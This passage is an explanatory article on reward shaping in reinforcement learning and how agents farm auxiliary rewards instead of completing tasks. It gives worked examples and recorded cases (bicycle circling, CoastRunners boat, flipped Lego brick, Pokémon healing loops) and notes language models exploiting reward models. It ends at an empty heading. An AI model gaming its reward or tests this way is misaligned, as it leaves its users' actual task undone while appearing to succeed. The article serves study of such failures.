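# Reward shaping and how agents exploit it: auxiliary rewards collected instead of the task

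## What is reward shaping, and what does it mean to farm a shaping reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task, so that the agent gets some guidance before it has ever succeeded. Sometimes the agent learns to collect the extra rewards and leaves the task undone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells the standard example, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles collecting it instead of reaching the goal.

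### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, the learner, called an agent, observes the current state of its environment (for the bicycle, how far it leans and which way it points) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Many tasks divide into episodes that end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a fall or the end of a game.

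The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) defines it with five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

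The agent learns to raise its return, which is the total reward over an episode or a lifetime with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a delay reduces the value of a reward. A delay of 100 steps cuts a reward of 1 to about 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and to about 0.00003 with $\gamma = 0.9$. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. The agent receives information about the designer's purpose only through the rewards and the discount factor.

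### Why a reward for success alone is hard to learn from

Most problems have an obvious natural reward. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) gives the examples of winning or losing for games and profit for financial problems. But agents tend to receive such rewards rarely. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) uses the example of checkers, where the reward is 0 on every move until the game ends. Researchers call such rewards sparse.

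Suppose an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal $n$ moves away. Each state offers four actions, only one of which is right, and any mistake ends the episode. An untrained agent picking at random reaches the goal with probability $(1/4)^n$. For five moves that is 1 in 1,024, for ten about one in a million, and for twenty about one in a trillion. Until the first success, every episode returns zero, whether the agent failed on the first move or the last, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

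Many tasks are easier than this. If the agent moves left and right at random along a corridor of $n$ cells, with a wall behind the starting point, it reaches the far end after roughly $n^2$ steps on average. A corridor of 100 cells then takes about 10,000 steps, which is slow but feasible. The difficulty depends on how far a wrong move sets the agent back and how many routes lead to the goal. Still, the exponential case is common enough to worry about. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of states the agent could reach before a reward grows exponentially with the reward's delay.

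After an agent wins its first long game of checkers, it still has to work out which of its moves helped it win. This is called the credit assignment problem. The more decisions there are between a move and the reward, the weaker the evidence the reward provides about that move.

Suppose the designer of the four-action task adds a small reward after every right move. The agent finds the right first move after about four tries, repeats it, finds the second after about four more, and so on. It needs about $4n$ episodes instead of $4^n$. When the goal is ten moves away, that is about forty episodes instead of a million. Laud and DeJong define a task's reward horizon as, roughly, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. The extra rewards here cut the horizon from ten to one. Laud and DeJong proved that, for a simple learning algorithm of their own, the experience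 needed grows exponentially with the reward horizon but does not depend on the total number of states, so a large task can be easy if its horizon is short.

### Adding a second reward

Call the original reward the task reward, $R$. It defines what the designer wants done, and the designer judges the agent by it. The extra reward is the auxiliary reward, $F$, which many papers call the shaping reward. The agent trains on the sum $R + F$, the shaped reward. In Bahrpeyma's notation, shaping replaces the process

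$$M = \langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle \quad \text{with} \quad M' = \langle S, A, T, R + F, \gamma \rangle.$$

The states, actions and the way the world works stay the same. The agent trains on $M'$ and the designer evaluates it on $M$.

That split raises the questions of whether a policy that is best for $M'$ is also best for $M$, and whether $M'$ is easier to learn. Theorists have answered the first question for certain forms of $F$. One family, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma finds much less theory on the second question.

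Laud and DeJong describe shaping as a way to convey prior knowledge to an otherwise ordinary learner. For example, a designer who believes that being nearer the goal or holding the ball is good can express that belief in $F$ as an extra reward. $F$ can also be a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, an earlier paper, defines shaping as a positive or negative increment to the task's own rewards. Designers usually write $F$ by hand, though Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, had an agent learn it from a series of easier, related tasks. In both cases $F$ is a guess about what helps, and it can encourage the right behavior but reward it by the wrong amount.

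### Where the word comes from

The psychologist B. F. Skinner used "shaping" for a way of training animals. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson traces the first printed use of the term to Skinner's 1951 magazine article *How to Teach Animals*, in which Skinner compares the trainer to a sculptor working a lump of clay. Peterson dates the first time Skinner shaped an animal by hand to 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl a small wooden ball on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill.

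In his instructions for teaching a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose, the trainer first rewards any movement, then turning toward the cupboard, then only moving nearer, and finally only bringing the nose close to the handle. Psychologists call this reinforcing successive approximations to the target behaviour. Each time the trainer raises the standard, the earlier approximation stops earning food, so the dog cannot keep getting food just by facing the cupboard.

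Robotics researchers took up shaping in the early 1990s. According to Lu and colleagues, Gullapalli and Barto (1992) used it to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard. In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to "shape" simulated and real robots toward a predefined target behaviour. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) trained a group of mobile robots to forage, giving them intermediate rewards, including some for measurable progress toward a particular goal.

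"Shaping" came to have a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues note that papers in the field sometimes use the word as psychologists do, but more often restrict it to methods that combine the shaping signal and the environment's reward into one signal. That definition no longer includes successive approximation or the withdrawal of old rewards. Laud and DeJong describe the added rewards as often static, meaning the designer fixes them before the agent encounters the task. If $F$ is static, the agent earns as much for its hundredth turn toward the cupboard as for its first.

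A trainer who watches and adjusts can also teach behaviour they do not want. Skinner's example is a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume and then answers only louder calls, raising the standard step by step as the dog's trainer did.

### Farming, and faults that resemble it

Farming means earning auxiliary reward in a way that leaves the task undone or done worse. The designer intends the agent to collect $F$ on the way to the goal. An agent that circles forever collecting $F$ is farming, and so is one that reaches the goal late because it circled first. Both agents have learned to do what their training rewards, which is to earn $R + F$.

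Because shaping keeps $R$ in place, the designer can measure this. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return that policy $\pi$ earns in task reward alone and $J_{R+F}(\pi)$ for its return in shaped reward. In the clearest case the agent has settled on a policy $\pi$ although another policy $\pi'$ does the task better:

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{while} \quad J_{R+F}(\pi) > J_{R+F}(\pi').$$

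When an agent farms a shaping reward, its return from shaping rises during training while its task return stays flat or falls. The designer has to log the two separately to see this pattern, because a plot of their sum looks like successful learning.

Other faults can also produce an agent that rides around without ever reaching the goal, and they need different fixes. Suppose the designer of the bicycle task wanted the agent to reach the goal but wrote a task reward for distance ridden. A circling agent would then score well on $R$ itself. Deleting $F$ would not help, and comparing the two returns would not reveal the problem, because $R$ measures the wrong thing.

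An agent that alters the sensor or program reporting its position, so that the program registers arrivals that never happened, is tampering with the reward channel. Farming differs from tampering because the agent leaves the channel alone and receives only rewards that the designer's rule prescribes.

An agent whose bicycle falls over in the first second of every episode also fails at the task, but it earns almost nothing from either reward. This failure to find reward is the problem shaping is meant to solve. The return in $F$ distinguishes this agent from one that farms, because it is near zero for the first and high for the second.

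The distinction between farming and a wrong task reward is less clear than these examples suggest, because it depends on what the designer counts as the task. Many practical reward functions add together terms for such things as speed, items collected and finishing. If nobody has said which terms define success and which are only there to help, the same behaviour can be considered either farming or a good score.

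### Adding to a reward versus replacing it

Knox and colleagues discuss two systems that learn from a person's approval. In Thomaz and Breazeal's system, an agent in a virtual kitchen learns from the sum of human reward and environmental reward. This is shaping in the sense used here, and the environmental reward remains available as a check. Knox and colleagues' own framework, TAMER, removes the task reward. The agent learns to predict how the trainer will respond and takes the action with the highest predicted score, so the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. Judging how well a TAMER agent performs the task therefore requires a measure from outside the training signal. Many tasks lack one, but in Tetris the researchers could count the lines cleared, which averaged 65.89 by the third game.

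Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, replaces the task reward, as TAMER does. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then use the model's score as the reward. Bahrpeyma classes this as reward replacement and restricts the theorems about shaping to the additive case. When nothing ties the substitute to an original reward, there is no defined answer to whether the best policy for the original task has stayed the same. A language model that exploits a flaw in its reward model is therefore more like an agent whose task reward is wrong than one that farms a shaping reward. Detecting the flaw takes an external standard, such as human judgement or a held-out evaluator. Language-model training can also be additive. A developer who rewards a correct final answer and adds a smaller reward for each good step of reasoning is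 using both a task reward $R$ and a shaping reward $F$.

Some papers on language models use "reward shaping" differently, to mean rescaling a single learned reward, for example by capping the reward model's score or flattening its upper end. This adds no second reward, so there is no $F$ to farm, but it can still change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always produces answers that score 5, while another produces answers that score 0 half the time and 12 the other half. The second has the higher average, 6 against 5. If all scores are capped at 8, its average drops to 4, and the first policy has the higher average. A related method spreads a fixed total reward over the steps of an episode, for example by dividing the score of a finished text among its words or word fragments. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from shaping too, because it only redistributes reward the agent was already due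 to receive.

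## How can collecting the hints pay better than finishing the task?

A designer gives a small reward for each useful step and a large one for success, but the agent can often earn more by collecting the small reward repeatedly, since it can collect the large one only once. A penalty can also make giving up score higher than finishing, and a detour past a few bonuses can gain more reward than the delay loses. In all these situations, farming is the best policy for $R + F$. Sometimes finishing would earn the most reward, but the agent never discovers this.

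### A loop that pays

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and can step forward or back. Entering cell 4 gives the task reward of 10 and ends the episode. To help the agent, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back, so the agent receives 11 in total for the last step into the goal.

Walking straight to the goal returns

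$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + 11\gamma^3,$$

which is about 13.6 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that steps between cells 0 and 1 for ever earns 1 on every second step:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

or about 50.3. This is a positive cycle, a loop of states that yields net auxiliary reward each time round. The looping agent earns no task reward at all. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the two figures are about 12.3 and 10.3, and walking to the goal wins.

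The agent can do better than the loop at the start by walking to cell 3 and then going back and forth between cells 3 and 2. It collects three rewards in a row before its first unrewarded step back, for a return of about 51.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$. All the loops give a reward of 1 every two steps, so the agent gains by delaying that first step back as long as possible. It therefore heads straight for the goal in cell 4 but starts looping just before reaching it.

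From cell 3, finishing is worth 11 and going back and forth forever is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The best policy switches where these are equal, at $11\gamma^2 + \gamma - 11 = 0$, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.956$. The agent should finish at once if $\gamma$ is below that value, but above it the agent should never finish, because if one lap is worth the delay, so is the next.

Raising the goal reward to 100 only moves the switch to about $\gamma = 0.995$, and with $\gamma = 1$ no finite goal reward is enough. With no goal reward, the switch falls to about 0.618. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived the same figure for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert and has no separate task reward. They assume that each move the expert would make earns a fixed reward and any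 other move earns nothing. Once $\gamma$ passes 0.618, an agent can earn more than the expert by following it to the last step before the goal and then alternating wrong moves with right ones.

An agent can earn more reward by repeating a step just once before finishing the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, and an imitator that goes back to state 1 once before finishing. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns more only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. Under the learned reward analysed in the paper, it is about 63%, so the imitator's route earns more.

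Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same problem in rewards given by people. They built 19 models of human approval, each from one person's feedback to a simulated car that had to climb a hill, and trained agents on each model at a range of discount factors. Human approval replaced the task reward here instead of adding to it, but agents could still collect more reward by looping. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of the 19 models produced agents that did as badly as the test allowed, and with $\gamma = 1$ all 19 did. For 16 of the models, the agents that failed completely also collected more predicted approval than any that did better. Agents did best on the task when a low discount factor gave most weight to immediate reward, but this is an awkward remedy because it also gives almost no weight to a distant goal.

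Knox and Stone had more success changing the task itself. In a small grid world, they sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let it keep collecting rewards, instead of ending the episode. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. The same change works in the corridor. Walking from cell 0 to cell 4 yields 14 in four steps, or 3.5 a step, while the loop yields 0.5 a step. Even without the goal's 10, walking yields 1 a step. Looping yielded more in the original corridor because the agent could collect no more rewards after finishing.

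A designer can also look for loops directly. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on long visual tasks, calls a progress reward loop-neutral if its rewards sum to zero over any sequence that ends where it began. In the corridor, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 1, so the hints there are not loop-neutral. Subtracting 1 for each step back would bring the total to zero. Potential-based rewards have a discounted version of this property, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards outside that family.

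### Waiting beside the goal

An agent can collect a reward repeatedly without going round in a loop. Suppose a goal pays 10 and ends the episode, and the designer adds 1 for each step the agent spends near it. An agent next to the goal can enter and get 10, or it can stay where it is and get

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Waiting one more step reduces the value of the goal by only 1%, or 0.1, so any bonus above 0.1 per step makes waiting worthwhile. That is a hundredth of the goal reward, and a designer could easily think it negligible.

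Sending the agent back to the start is a less reliable fix here. If the start is 20 steps from the goal, an agent that collects 10 on each trip averages about 0.5 per step, while waiting still earns 1 per step.

A time limit can make the problem harder to notice. If every episode stops after 200 steps and the agent can observe the current step, its best plan is to wait for 199 steps and enter the goal on the last. Its success rate would be 100%, so only the time it took would look wrong.

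If designers reward an agent at every step for its level of progress, it can collect more by stalling than by finishing. *ViStep-RL* compares an attempt that stalls just short of success with one that progresses steadily to it. An attempt that stays at 90% progress for all 20 steps collects a total reward of 18, while one that rises evenly and finishes on the twentieth step collects 10.5.

A steady auxiliary reward also gives an agent more to lose by taking risks. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) considers an agent that earns a reward for keeping a bicycle balanced. If turning toward the goal might cause a fall, the agent may do best to ride in circles, since falling would end its balancing rewards.

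### Getting out early

A penalty for each time step, the obvious fix for an agent that delays finishing, encourages the agent to end the episode sooner in any way it can, including by failing the task.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of $-1$ for each step and $+10$ for reaching the goal, which is 15 steps away. One step away in the other direction is a crash that gives $-3$ and also ends the episode. Without discounting, reaching the goal totals $-15 + 10 = -5$ and crashing totals $-1 - 3 = -4$, so the agent gets a higher total by crashing. The totals would be equal if the goal were 14 steps away, and reaching the goal would be better if it were any closer. An agent that starts from a different place each time could therefore learn to reach the goal when it starts nearby and crash when it starts farther away.

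Waiting and crashing both depend on the reward the agent receives after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that many imitation-learning algorithms implicitly treat this reward as zero. The agent then avoids ending the episode if ordinary steps give positive rewards, and does better by ending it early if they give negative ones. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of three-state tests for this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed tendency to end episodes early does badly on the first and well on the second.

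A time penalty can work when reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Jena and colleagues trained agents on small grid worlds using a reward that was always negative. In the simpler grids, the agents learned to reach the goal even when the reward was the same for every move and contained no information about the expert, because only reaching the goal stopped the penalties. The method failed in grids where the episode could end in other ways. In one, opening any of four coloured doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success.

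### One-off bonuses on a detour

Giving each bonus only once per episode stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly. *ELLA* (2021), which rewards agents for completing subtasks described in language, limits its bonuses this way for that reason. But Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-off bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

Suppose a goal worth 10 is ten steps away, and a detour that adds 20 steps passes three bonuses worth 1 each, on steps 5, 15 and 25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route returns about 9.1. The detour delays the goal until step 30 and cuts its discounted value to about 7.5, but the bonuses add 2.6, for a total of 10.1. The agent gives up about 1.7 in task reward to gain 2.6 in auxiliary reward, so it still reaches the goal every time but takes three times as long.

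*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) used a reward with this weakness. Its agent moves from one street panorama to the next and succeeds when it comes within 100 metres of the goal. Between 200 and 100 metres away, it earns early rewards that grow from zero to the full goal reward as it approaches. To prevent harvesting, the researchers gave these rewards only once per panorama and only when the agent was getting closer. They acknowledged that a longer path could still earn "slightly more", but the formula allows quite a large difference. If each panorama brings the agent 10 metres closer, it collects nine early rewards totalling 4.5 times the goal reward. On an oblique route that brings it only 5 metres closer each time, it collects nineteen, totalling 9.5 times the goal reward (ignoring discounting). The researchers reported only the rewards at the goal, so the early ones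 did not inflate their results.

*ELLA* goes further and subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful episode, so that success returns the same amount with or without shaping. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, because otherwise the agent would get no guidance from them, so the bonuses have to be small. A goal worth 10 that takes 100 steps to reach has a discounted value of about 3.7 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that collected five bonuses of 1 early and then failed would earn more than one that succeeded.

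### When finishing pays best but the agent never learns it

In every example so far, a perfect learner would farm the auxiliary rewards because this earns more reward than finishing the task. A less capable learner can end up farming them even when finishing would earn more.

Suppose that in a longer corridor, the goal gives a reward of 10 and is eight steps from the start, and the agent receives 0.05 for each step it spends in the starting cell. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying there forever is worth 5 and walking to the goal is worth about 9.3, so finishing is still the best policy under the shaped reward. But the agent finds the bonus within its first few moves, when it has no evidence that the goal exists.

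If the agent stepped forward or back at random, with a wall behind the starting cell, it would reach the goal after 72 steps on average. If it has instead learned to head back to the starting cell from anywhere in the corridor, and steps forward only one time in twenty, the average rises to about 20 billion steps, which is longer than any training run would last.

A learner can get stuck like this without any shaping. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) tested agents in a maze with two exits, one worth 0.5 and easy to reach, the other worth 1 and harder to reach. Both rewards belonged to the task, but an agent could settle for the easy exit. The paper's method learned to place auxiliary rewards along the path to the better exit, and as training went on the agent reached that exit more often and the worse one less.

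Knox and Stone also found that the learning algorithm matters. The agents that did well in their restarting task repeatedly recalculated the value of every state. Performance dropped when they switched to an algorithm that, like many common ones, mostly updated states near the agent. Knox and Stone think the cause was again that people's rewards were mostly positive.

To tell a stuck learner from one whose best policy has changed, a designer can take any policy that finishes the task, such as a script or a recorded demonstration, and compute its discounted return in shaped reward. In the long corridor a script earns 9.3 and the agent earns 5, so the agent is stuck, and more exploration or a demonstration could help. In the five-cell corridor at $\gamma = 0.99$ a script earns 13.6 and the looping agent 51.2. More training will not help there, since the agent is already doing what pays best.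 (If the script earns less than the agent, there may still be some better way of finishing that beats both, so the test is more decisive in one direction than the other.)

When collecting the hints earns the most reward, more training can make an agent worse at the task. In Knox and Stone's car task with $\gamma = 1$, agents performed well at first and then dropped quickly to the worst possible score.

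### Why not just make the bonus smaller?

A natural response is to shrink the bonus by multiplying the auxiliary reward $F$ by a weight $w$, so that the agent trains on $R + wF$. For each example, the table gives the returns at $w = 1$ and the weight below which finishing the task becomes the best policy.

| Example | Finishing | Farming | Finishing is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping in the five-cell corridor, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 13.6 | 51.2 | $w < 0.205$ |
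| Waiting beside the goal, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 10 | 100 | $w < 0.1$ |
| Crashing to escape a time penalty, $\gamma = 1$ | −5 | −4 | $w < 0.93$ |
| Taking the detour, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 9.1 | 10.1 | $w < 0.64$ |
| Staying in the starting cell, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 9.3 | 5 | already best at $w = 1$ |

A lower weight can fix the first four, but the designer has to know how low to set it. The limit depends on the discount factor and on details such as the length of the detour. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the limit for the corridor loop drops from 0.205 to about 0.02, and with $\gamma = 1$, no positive weight prevents either looping or waiting. Parr calls this kind of balancing tricky in practice.

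A hint can also be too small to guide the agent. Suppose the task itself subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the energy used in each move in the five-cell corridor, with no penalty for standing still. A hint of 0.02 doesn't offset that penalty, so an agent that has never reached the goal gets more reward by standing still. The penalty also makes looping less rewarding, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ any hint between 0.05 and about 0.12 would guide the agent and leave finishing as the best policy. That range is narrow and would be hard to hit without calculating it in advance.

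Sometimes a bonus is too small for the learning algorithm to pick up. In that case, *ELLA* suggests multiplying both the bonus and the task reward by a constant. This leaves their ratio unchanged, so it cannot help if the bonus is too small compared with the task's penalties.

Lowering the bonus's weight may not help a stuck agent either. Even at a tenth of its original size, the bonus in the starting cell is still the only reward the agent has ever received.

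Wang and colleagues tried three weights for an exploration bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states that are hard to predict. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On a small grid, it succeeded 14.8% of the time with a weight of 0.1 and 100% with a weight of 0.01. Agents with no bonus succeeded 99.8% of the time on that grid, so the lower weight may have helped only by making the bonus too small to interfere. On a larger grid, agents without a bonus needed help, succeeding only 2.3% of the time, but success with the bonus stayed below 1% at all three weights. Agents given a hand-written reward whose bonus sizes the researchers had tuned succeeded 100% of the time on the larger grid.

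## What have agents done in the recorded cases?

To collect reward, agents have ridden a bicycle in circles, jittered against a football, driven a racing boat round a lagoon, turned a toy brick upside down and picked fights so they could recover from them. Only the fighting case comes from an experiment that trained agents both with and without the reward that caused the behaviour. Reward from human trainers raises the same problem, and researchers disagree about whether a learner should add up that reward over time.

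### The bicycle

In the oldest of these cases, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing half of the work in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

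The agent got extra reward for progress as it rode toward the goal. According to the usual account, it learned to ride in circles because riding away carried no penalty.

The loop is a positive cycle. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000. On a circle with a radius of 10 metres, the bicycle moves 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres away again, so each lap earns 20. Ignoring discounting, fifty laps earn as much as the whole journey, and the agent can keep circling to earn more. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each metre the bicycle moves away, a lap earns nothing.

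In Parr's version, the agent circled to protect a reward for balancing. The repair depends on which reward caused the circling, because a penalty for riding away counters a reward for progress but leaves a reward for balancing in place. Randløv's article fits Parr's version poorly, because an agent that learned to balance from penalties alone had no balancing reward to protect. However, the article does not cover the ride to the goal.

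### The soccer player and the racing boat

Ng and colleagues discussed another early case in 1999, a soccer-playing agent whose task was to score goals. Its designers added a reward for touching the ball. According to Parr, the agent "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Each touch is quick, and the agent can repeat it throughout the game. Shooting sends the ball away, so trying to score would interrupt the touch rewards.

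A designer could reward the agent for gaining the ball and subtract the same amount when it loses the ball, instead of adjusting the sizes of the two rewards. Touching and releasing the ball would then earn no net reward, and by shooting, the agent would lose only what it had earned for winning possession.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example of the fault, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

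The agent found a lagoon away from the main route where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, its score was higher than any boat could get by completing the course in the normal way.

Whether this counts as farming a shaping reward depends on what one takes the task reward to be. OpenAI trained the agent only on the score, with no separate reward for finishing. There were therefore no two returns to compare, and removing the reward for hitting targets would have left the agent with no reward at all. That makes the boat closer to a case of a wrong task reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article on agents that satisfy the literal wording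 of an objective, call the targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That describes how the targets work for a human player, who already knows that the point is to finish.

OpenAI's article suggested three fixes but tested none of them. The agent could imitate people playing the game, since most people try to finish. People could judge some of its episodes, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer what racing games usually reward. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained this last way, on games with a small penalty for leaving the road, might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were much higher. A more modest fix would have been to reward each target only once per lap, which removes the incentive to wait for targets to reappear but still leaves finishing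 unrewarded.

### The upside-down brick

An agent can also collect a shaping reward without repeating a loop, by meeting the reward's condition in a way the designer did not foresee. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated six-joint robot arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. By default, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, and an arm moving at random will almost never grasp a brick, carry it and line it up in that time, so the researchers also designed shaping rewards for the stages of the task.

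Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for the height of a red brick's bottom face, measured when its arm was not touching the brick. The designers expected the agent to raise that face by placing the red brick on a blue one, but it flipped the red brick over instead.

The measurement could not distinguish stacking from flipping because a brick's bottom face is about one brick's height above the table both when it sits on another brick of the same size and when it lies upside down on the table. Flipping therefore earned about as much as stacking, without requiring a careful grasp or alignment.

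The designer has to change the condition for the reward, because a smaller reward would not have helped the agent tell a flip from a stack. Krakovna and colleagues list two requirements that would rule out the flip: the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. They warn that it is easy to forget one such requirement.

Popov and colleagues also reported agents that stacked bricks reliably after fewer than 10 million time steps of practice, which they equated to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. When they also started some attempts partway through the task, using states from successful attempts, agents needed only about 1 million steps. The same line of work thus produced both a successful use of shaping and the flipped brick, a much better-known failure of reward design.

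### Healing for profit in Pokémon Red

A later experiment measured the fault seen in the bicycle case. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the opening hours of a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks through towns and caves with a team of creatures that fight other creatures. The agents had to beat the first gym leader, Brock, cross a cave called Mt. Moon and reach Cerulean City. Skilled human players needed about 11,000 button presses on average to get that far.

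Rewards for finishing such a journey would be hopelessly sparse, so the researchers paid for smaller things:

- 2 for each completed event, such as beating a trainer or advancing the story;
- 0.005 for each map square the agent had not yet visited in the episode;
- an amount that grew with the team's total level, at a quarter of the usual rate once the total passed 22;
- 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, summed over the team.

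The event reward comes closest to a task reward, though some events were optional. The others were meant to guide the agent toward the task. Healing helps a player survive, but the formula rewarded health gained and did not penalize health lost. An agent that got hurt and recovered therefore gained reward overall, as the bicycle agent did by riding away from the goal and back. Restoring one creature from zero to full health gave a reward of 2.5, more than the agent got for advancing the story by one step.

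Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur exploited the healing reward the most. In Mt. Moon they fought wild Zubats, whose Leech Life attack heals the Zubat. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed restored its own health, so a battle could continue almost endlessly and keep producing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Poké Center, a kind of hospital, and collected another reward. These agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 23 for the human players. Although 94% of their episodes reached Mt. Moon, none got to Cerulean City.

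Pleines and colleagues then trained agents without the healing reward. They ran each version five times from different random starting points and scored it on 30 episodes per run.

| Agent | Reached Cerulean City, with healing reward | Without | Heals per episode, with healing reward | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% | 399 | 9 |
| Charmander | 53% | 88% | 26 | 3 |
| Squirtle | 85% | 91% | 13 | 1 |
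| Squirtle, faster text and no battle animations | 93% | 73% | 48 | 3 |
| Agent picks its own starter | 75% | 45% | 34 | 6 |

The comparison for Bulbasaur is very clear. The game and the training method were the same, and removing one reward stopped the endless battles and let some agents through the cave. The other rows are less clear because results varied a lot between runs and the researchers selected the best evaluation point for each version, so a gap such as 85% against 91% means little.

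The healing reward also kept agents visiting Poké Centers, which they almost stopped doing when it was removed. A player whose whole team faints reappears at the last Poké Center visited, or at home if there has been none, so agents that skipped the centres had to walk back from the start of the game after every defeat. Without the reward, the share of Squirtle agents that beat the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7%. Removing a reward that agents exploit can therefore also remove useful guidance. A penalty for lost health would have cancelled the gain from getting hurt and kept some reason to heal, but the researchers did not try it. It might also have made agents reluctant to fight.

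The same reward led to a different loop in some of the other versions. Agents fought wild creatures near the first town and went home to be healed by the player's mother. This happened in at least one run out of five for agents that started with Charmander, agents with a memory and agents that picked their own starter.

The reward for new squares shows that a hint can be useful only within a narrow range. Agents without it visited 35 squares on average and reached none of the milestones. Agents given ten times the standard reward did little but explore, avoided battles and menus to save time, and beat Brock in only 4% of episodes. Yet they visited fewer squares than agents with the standard reward, about 3,300 against 4,300, probably because each completed event extended the episode and they completed few.

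Agents that could pick their own starter Pokémon consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against Brock, because it stood closest. Squirtle, the best choice, required one more button press. With a discount factor of 0.997, a one-step delay reduced the immediate event reward of 2 by 0.3%, or 0.006. Beating Brock also earned a reward of 2, but it took more than 3,000 steps on average, which discounted that reward to about 0.0002. The agents therefore gained more discounted reward by collecting the immediate reward one step sooner than by beating Brock.

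*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes a later system for the same game and reports that heavily shaped agents often degenerate into repeated action loops, pointless menu presses and wandering. The system combines new rewards with mechanisms in the software around the game that counter loops and repeated button presses. Such mechanisms can stop behaviour their designers have already seen, but an endless Zubat battle would be harder to catch because it looks like ordinary play from one moment to the next.

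### When people give the reward

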